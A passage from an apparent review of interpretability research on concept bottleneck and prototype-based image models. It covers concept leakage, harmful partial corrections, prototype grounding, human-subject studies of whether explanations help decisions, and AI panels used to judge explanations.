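The larger model also responded better to corrections, but it hardly responded to them without the extra training term. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the larger and strict models. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, close to the 4.45 shared by two strict models with different random starts. Without the extra term, only 2.01 were the same. He concludes that the larger model uses its concepts much as the strict model does, so it is unclear in what sense the larger model is less interpretable.

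These results show that corrections can be useful despite leakage. They are less convincing about interpretability, because comparing the five largest weights leaves out nearly all of the 500 unnamed numbers. Together, those numbers can have a large effect even if each has a small weight, and they presumably account for most of the 25.7-point gain in accuracy.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list of concepts is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. Its concept scores can't fully explain the species, but they do show how the model calculated its answer. Someone who wants to know why the model made a particular decision may need that explanation more than the extra accuracy. His argument is much stronger for someone who mainly wants the right answer and a way to improve it.

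### Corrections that make the prediction worse

Espinosa Zarlenga's training term covers the case in which a person corrects every concept. In practice, a birder might check only three attributes out of fifty. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, studied the effects of such partial corrections in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026).

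Suppose a network usually misses the spots on the wings of species B. For one such bird, the unnamed numbers help give B 4 points and species A 2 points, so the network correctly predicts B. A spotted wing is worth 3 points to A. When a birder notices the spots and correctly sets the spotted-wing score to 1, A rises to 5 points and the prediction becomes wrong. This happens because the final step adapted to the network's usual mistake during training.

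Verghese and colleagues define the harm from correcting a set of concepts $S$ as

$$\eta(S) = \mathcal{R}_S - \mathcal{R}_{\varnothing},$$

where $\mathcal{R}_S$ is the model's average penalty for wrong predictions after the correction and $\mathcal{R}_{\varnothing}$ is the penalty before it. They prove that the harm can be arbitrarily large even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as anyone likes. The two conditions describe what information the representation contains, but not how the final step responds when somebody changes it. The proof shows that such cases exist, not that they are common.

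To see how common harm is in practice, they trained models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training term, correcting all 50 concepts helped on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the average penalty was at some point higher than before any correction.

Their remedy penalises every single correction that makes the prediction worse:

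$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\;\ell_{S\cup\{i\}} - \ell_S\big)\Big]$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the penalty for one photograph after correcting the concepts in $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. Both $S$ and $i$ are chosen at random during training. On birds, this change reduced the share of harmful orders from 91.2% to 51.4%, and the average of each model's worst harm from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy was 78.2% before the change and 78.1% after.

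The 91.2% figure overstates the harm, because an order counts as harmful even if the penalty rises only very slightly at one of its 50 steps. However, these results are averages over many photographs, and a correction that is nearly harmless on average could still ruin the prediction for a particular bird. Harm was also greater when the chosen concepts left out more information about the species, which is when Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage most useful.

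### Concepts tied to pictures

Even a model with no measurable leakage leaves the user to trust that "brown hair" means brown hair. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, make this easier to check by combining named concepts with prototypes. Their model first divides an image into parts, such as the hair and the face, and compares each part's embedding with a set of learned prototypes. A softmax turns the similarities into shares $q_j$. Each prototype $j$ has a picture and a probability $\pi_{j,l}$ for every concept $l$. The probability of the concept for that part of the image is

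$$\sum_j q_j\,\pi_{j,l},$$

which the model rounds to 0 or 1. The final step uses only these hard scores.

A user can read the prototypes as a table, with a picture in each row and its concepts beside it. In the model for celebrity faces, one row pairs a picture of hair with the concepts "bangs", "blond hair" and "wavy hair". To find out what "brown hair" means in the model, the user looks up all the pictures with that concept. Since several pictures can share a concept, comparing them may also show which features don't matter to it, such as the hairstyle.

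Two training steps keep each picture faithful to its prototype. The model turns each prototype into a picture and recalculates the prototype's embedding from that picture, so the prototype can't contain information that the picture lacks. Halfway through training, the model also replaces each prototype with the nearest real image part, as ProtoPNet does in projection.

Colamonaco and colleagues compared the new model with a standard concept bottleneck model and an opaque network:

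| Dataset | Measure | Opaque network | Standard bottleneck | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Concepts | – | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| | Final label | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Celebrity faces | Concepts | – | 81.3% | 78.5% |
| | Final label | 84.7% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Birds | Concepts | – | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| | Final label | 64.5% | 63.6% | 63.4% |

The prototypes reduced accuracy noticeably only on faces, where concept accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points.

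A user can also repair the table. Colamonaco and colleagues trained a model on images of digits, some with wrong concept labels, so some prototypes showed one digit but had the label of another. Removing those prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their labels raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. Each edit applies to every future image that matches the prototype, whereas an ordinary concept correction applies to one image.

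Correcting one concept in an image may change others too. If a user says that a part isn't red, the model can rule out every prototype with the concept "red", and the prototypes that remain may have different concepts. This made corrections more effective on birds, where many concepts are related, but less effective on faces.

The table makes some errors visible, but it doesn't guarantee that the model uses the pictures as a person would. A neural network still matches image parts to prototypes, and Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments with noise and compressed photographs showed that such a network can do this for reasons people can't see. Calculating the embedding from the prototype's picture doesn't prevent this, because the picture also contains traces of compression.

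Another weakness of the bird model is that it treats the whole photograph as one part. Each prototype is an entire bird with a list of attributes, so its picture doesn't show which region supports "red beak". The model could in effect recognise the kind of bird first and then look up its attributes, whereas a concept bottleneck is supposed to predict the kind of bird from its attributes.

Tying concepts to examples could also reduce labelling. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes a method by Andolfi and Giunchiglia that averages the embeddings of a few labelled examples to make a prototype for each concept. They aim to prevent reasoning shortcuts, in which a model reaches the right label through the wrong concepts. They prove that one labelled example per concept can limit these shortcuts as effectively as labelling every image, provided that each concept forms a separate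 cluster in the embedding space. This condition is hard to meet for concepts such as beak colour and wing pattern, which occur together in the same photograph.

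## Do prototype and concept explanations help people understand a model?

Prototype and concept explanations help people with some tasks more than others. People can often recognise the part that a prototype shows, but they agree with the network's matches much less often. Compared with seeing the model's prediction alone, seeing an explanation as well improves decisions for some tasks and some people but not others. These abilities are separate, so a birder might recognise a prototype as a sparrow's head, reject its match with a patch of bark, and still work out which species the network chose.

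### Recognising prototypes and agreeing with matches

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, tested the three abilities in separate experiments with workers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The researchers trained six prototype networks on photographs of birds, cars, and cat-like and dog-like animals, and added ACE, a method that extracts groups of similar patches from an ordinary network.

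In the first experiment, workers saw prototypes from two methods and chose those that marked only a relevant, identifying part of the animal or car. In the second, they saw two prototypes, each next to the region it had matched in a new photograph, and chose the prototypes that were conceptually similar to their matched regions. In both experiments, they could choose one, both or neither. In the third, they tried to predict the network's decision from its explanation.

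| Method | Prototypes accepted | Matches accepted | Decisions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | – |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

Workers accepted more than half of every method's prototypes but less than half of its matches. Accepting a prototype doesn't prove that they knew what it stood for, because nobody asked them to name the feature that mattered.

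The figures for matches may overstate how critical people were. A worker who always chose exactly one of the two matches would choose 50% of them, however good they were. The actual average was about 36%, so workers must have rejected both matches in at least 28% of the comparisons. That is a lot, but it doesn't mean they would have rejected 64% of the matches if they had seen them one at a time.

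*DisParQ* (2026) describes a more demanding test of recognition. Its 120 participants saw a picture of a concept and chose which of four regions identified by the model matched it, or "None of the above". To answer correctly, a person has to form an idea of the concept and apply it to a new region. Guessing would be right at most 25% of the time. Participants were right 69% of the time with DisParQ, a model that learns concepts for object parts without labels, 60% with PIP-Net and 52% with a third method, CFM.

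### Spotting wrong predictions

An explanation is most useful when it helps people notice that a model is wrong. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations do this, with 950 Mechanical Turk workers in 19 studies of 50 people each. They compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with two methods that produce relevance maps. GradCAM explains an ordinary network after training, and BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small regions of the image.

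In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the correct species, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows the results for birds. The last column covers only photographs that the model classified correctly.

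| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct species picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. However, the agreement task had no condition without explanations, because the researchers had hidden the species names and participants would have had no basis for judging the predictions. The results show that the explanations often failed to expose errors, but not that they caused people to believe the wrong predictions, since people may trust a computer's answer by default.

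Relevance maps for an ordinary network led to more correct choices in the distinction task than either prototype network did. This is some evidence against the view that transparent models provide better explanations, but participants may just have picked the map that covered the bird most neatly. When the ordinary network was wrong, participants identified the correct species only 26.4% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. Kim and colleagues didn't run this part of the test with the prototype networks.

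Kim and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar each prototype was to its match. For ProtoTree, the ratings had almost no correlation with the network's scores (0.06), which fits Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that machine and human similarity differ. The evidence for ProtoPNet is weaker. Kim and colleagues found no significant relationship, but their reported significance levels imply only ten data points, presumably one for each of the ten prototypes in an explanation. With so few, even a correlation of 0.6 wouldn't have been significant.

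### How much of the explanation to show

Davoodi and colleagues object that HIVE tested only two prototype networks, both on the same dataset, and used fine-grained ratings, which people may interpret differently. They also object that it displayed prototypes as rectangles, which can include parts of the bird even when the similarity map points to the background. Finally, HIVE grouped prototypes by class and hid their similarity scores, which Davoodi and colleagues call the opposite of how many such networks work.

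Kim and colleagues explained in the original paper why they simplified the explanations. A full ProtoPNet explanation for one species contains ten prototypes with source images, heat maps, scores and weights. ProtoTree's tree has 511 decision nodes, and pilot participants found it overwhelming, so participants in the main study made only the last two decisions. Poor understanding of decision trees doesn't seem to explain ProtoTree's low results, since participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple tree correctly.

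The objection to grouping is unconvincing for ProtoPNet, because the model adds up the evidence for each species separately, as in Chen and colleagues' woodpecker example. Hiding the scores is a more serious problem, because people then can't tell when one very strong match outweighs several moderate ones.

But people who see the scores can ignore the images. In Davoodi and colleagues' third experiment, workers saw the ten most active prototypes, each with a class number and a confidence relative to the strongest match. They could add up the confidence for each class without looking at the pictures. Their 96.0% success rate with ProtoPNet is good evidence that people can follow its final computation, but not that they understand its prototypes.

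When ProtoPNet classifies a bird correctly, identifying the species and predicting the network's choice have the same answer. People chose that answer 54.5% of the time in HIVE, which didn't show them the network's scores, and 96.0% of the time in a study that did. The studies differ in other ways, but the scores probably explain much of the gap.

Davoodi and colleagues also used only photographs for which the ten strongest prototypes led to the same decision as the full model. For ProtoPool, this was true of 12% of decisions on birds, and using 100 of its 202 prototypes raised the share to only 39%. Each of ProtoPool's prototypes can count towards several classes, which may be why workers predicted fewer than half of its decisions.

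The participants in HIVE and in Davoodi and colleagues' study were online workers rather than bird experts, and many of the photographs they judged showed birds. Kim and colleagues chose birds partly because people who can't name the species have to rely on the explanation. But lay people may also miss differences that a birder would see at once. In *ProDG* (2026), which tests prototype-based explanations for trained networks, participants were less accurate on bird species than on everyday ImageNet categories. Kim and colleagues recommend testing explanations with bird experts.

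### Concept bottleneck models as decision support

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested whether concept explanations lead to better decisions. In the final samples, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent and 342 distinguished Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows.

Each person classified ten items with one of four kinds of support. The models used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds, and were right on eight of the ten items.

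| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

The label accounted for most of the improvement. People with concepts did not do significantly better overall than people with the label alone in either study. Always accepting the model's answer would have given 80% accuracy, and people with concepts were only two or three percentage points more accurate than that.

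The concepts helped people catch some of the model's mistakes. On emails that the model misclassified, people who saw only the label were right 55% of the time, while those who also saw the concepts but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time. So explanations don't always make people more likely to accept a wrong prediction.

People mostly changed concepts for good reasons. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and only 5% of the correct ones. They classified 88% of the sparrows correctly when they changed at least one concept, and 79% when they changed none. With emails, where it was less clear whether a concept was present, changing concepts made no significant difference.

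About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them from the sparrow study, the group's accuracy rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people shown only the label (p = 0.049). But the remaining participants may have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues argue that motivation can't be the whole explanation, because the same exclusion didn't help with emails. However, being careful may help more with photographs, where a close look can settle the question, than with emails.

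The bird task was also unusually favourable. It involved only two species, and the researchers chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand. A model for 200 species with 112 concepts would be much harder to use.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 104 people played Blackjack with advice from a concept bottleneck model. Its concepts described the cards, such as the total value of the player's hand. People who saw the concepts chose the best move significantly more often than people who saw only the advice. With the more accurate of two models, the rates were 91.0% and 84.6%. Letting people change the concepts did not significantly improve their choices further. The groups had only 13 people each, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

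Koh and colleagues showed that replacing wrong concept scores with the true ones makes a model more accurate. Furby and colleagues tested what happens when people make the corrections. In most cases the concept scores became more accurate, but the final predictions improved only with the less accurate Blackjack model. People don't correct every error, and some moved the sliders just to see what would happen. The result also fits Verghese and colleagues' finding that correcting only some concepts can make a prediction worse.

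### Studies with clinicians

Furby and colleagues also tested 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology, who each diagnosed ten skin lesions. Those who changed concepts were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. The model alone was right on 70% of the images. Every clinician had the model's help, so the study can't show whether that help affected their accuracy.

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head, first without help, then with predictions from an adapted ProtoPNet, and finally with its prototypes as well.

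| Stage | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 days |
| With predictions | 15.7 days |
| With predictions and prototypes | 14.3 days |
| Model alone | 9.4 days |

The predictions made a large difference, but the further improvement with prototypes wasn't significant. It could also have come from practice, because everyone saw the prototypes in the last stage. Even with the prototypes, the clinicians' average error was about five days larger than the model's.

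The effect of prototypes varied widely between clinicians. Six became more accurate, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI didn't predict who would benefit. One clinician wrote that the heat maps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image", a complaint about the matches rather than the prototypes. Average confidence rose slightly but significantly, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, although accuracy hadn't clearly improved.

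The clinicians normally estimate fetal age by measuring structures in the image and had not been trained to judge it by eye. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that explanations based on visual similarity may not fit how these clinicians usually reason. Experts who already compare images by eye might find these explanations more useful.

In a study described in *Proto-Caps*, six radiologists diagnosed lung nodules with a model that combines scores for named attributes with prototypes. The model's explanations made the radiologists more accurate when the model was right, but tended to make a wrong diagnosis more likely when it was wrong. The radiologists still reported that the explanations were useful and matched their own diagnostic criteria. The explanations persuaded them but didn't help them tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

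Bogani and colleagues found the opposite for misclassified emails. One possible reason is that people can check for themselves whether an email asks for a reply, while the attributes of a lung nodule are harder to verify. With six radiologists, the difference could also be due to chance.

Other research on explainable AI in medicine is just as mixed. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* includes 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. The review covers explanations of all kinds, so it is weak evidence about prototypes or concepts in particular.

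### Simulated users

Studies with clinicians are slow and expensive, so many researchers simulate the user instead. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) describes a simulation in which a program corrected every wrong concept in a concept bottleneck model for cancer images, using the true labels. This raised the AUC for diagnosis by 0.011 for breast masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. No radiologist took part, and a real one wouldn't know in advance which concepts were wrong.

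In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) also use simulation, but to find out why concept bottleneck models fail. They generated pictures of two types of fictional robot, with a known rule linking body parts to type, so they could change the concepts or the source of the corrections while keeping everything else the same. The corrections came from a simulated expert, which identified each concept correctly 80% of the time, and from a language model. An ordinary network had an accuracy of about 88%. The table shows the accuracy of a standard concept bottleneck model before and after correction of all the concepts it was uncertain about.

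| Concepts | Before | Perfect corrections | Simulated expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| An incomplete list | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 53.3% |

Only perfect corrections to the right concepts made the model clearly more accurate than the ordinary network. The concept list in the data lacked some of the foot shapes in the test pictures, so even with every concept corrected, the model was right on only 77% of robots with those feet, compared with 92% of the others.

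Other failures came from the architecture. When someone corrects a concept in one design, ProbCBM, the model replaces that concept with one of two learned lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent". If the network has never learned to detect the concept, the two lists are nearly identical, so the correction has little effect.

When the labels came from CLIP, even perfect corrections made the model less accurate. Skirzyński and colleagues traced this to leakage by rounding the model's scores to 0 or 1. Accuracy fell by a similar amount because rounding erased the leaked information, even though it changed no concept from present to absent or the reverse.

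Tests with simulated experts may overstate how much real people's corrections would help. The simulated expert and the language model both identified about 80% of the concepts correctly, but across the true concepts and the incomplete list together, the expert achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections and the language model only 11%. The expert's errors were spread evenly, while the language model's were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Real people's errors probably cluster too, because the concepts that are hard for a network to identify may also be hard for people.

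### AI models as judges

Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) simulate people who evaluate explanations rather than people who use them in *CBX-Bench*. They first collected judgments from real participants, mostly university students. Each participant saw a photograph and its correct class, along with the prediction and five strongest concepts from each of two concept bottleneck models. Participants chose the more useful explanation or called the two equally good or equally bad. Three people judged each of 900 comparisons, for a total of 2,700 judgments.

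Participants often disagreed. All three gave the same answer in only 31.4% of the comparisons, counting both kinds of tie as one answer. Based on the published counts, two participants chosen at random would have agreed about half the time.

A panel of five AI models that can read images and text then rated each explanation from 1 to 9, and Karadag and colleagues added up the ratings. They compared the resulting rankings with the majority view of the participants:

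| Comparisons included | Panel's agreement with people | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| People preferred one explanation | 70.7% | 50.0% |
| People preferred one or called a tie | 56.9% | 34.9% |
| All three people preferred the same one | 83.3% | 50.0% |

The panel did much better than chance, but these figures are probably somewhat too high. Karadag and colleagues tried several rating scales and ways of combining the ratings, then chose the panel that agreed best with the same human judgments they used to evaluate it. The 83.3% figure also seems to be based on only 12 photographs, judging by the percentages for the separate datasets.

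The panel's advantage over a single model is also limited to comparisons where people had a preference. In those, the best single model agreed with people 63.3% of the time. When ties were included, it agreed 57.5% of the time, slightly more than the panel. A single model probably gives two explanations the same rating more often than the panel does, because adding five ratings makes ties rarer. Such a tie counts as an error whenever people preferred one of the explanations.

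Even perfect agreement between the AI panel and people would show only that the panel's ratings match people's preferences. The AI judges were told to rate "faithfulness" by whether the weights reflected plausible importance, so they were judging plausibility. If a score for "red wing" comes from the bird's head, the explanation will still look excellent to people and to the panel whenever the wing is red. Karadag and colleagues acknowledge that a high ranking doesn't prove an explanation faithful. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change the wing or the head and see whether the score changes.
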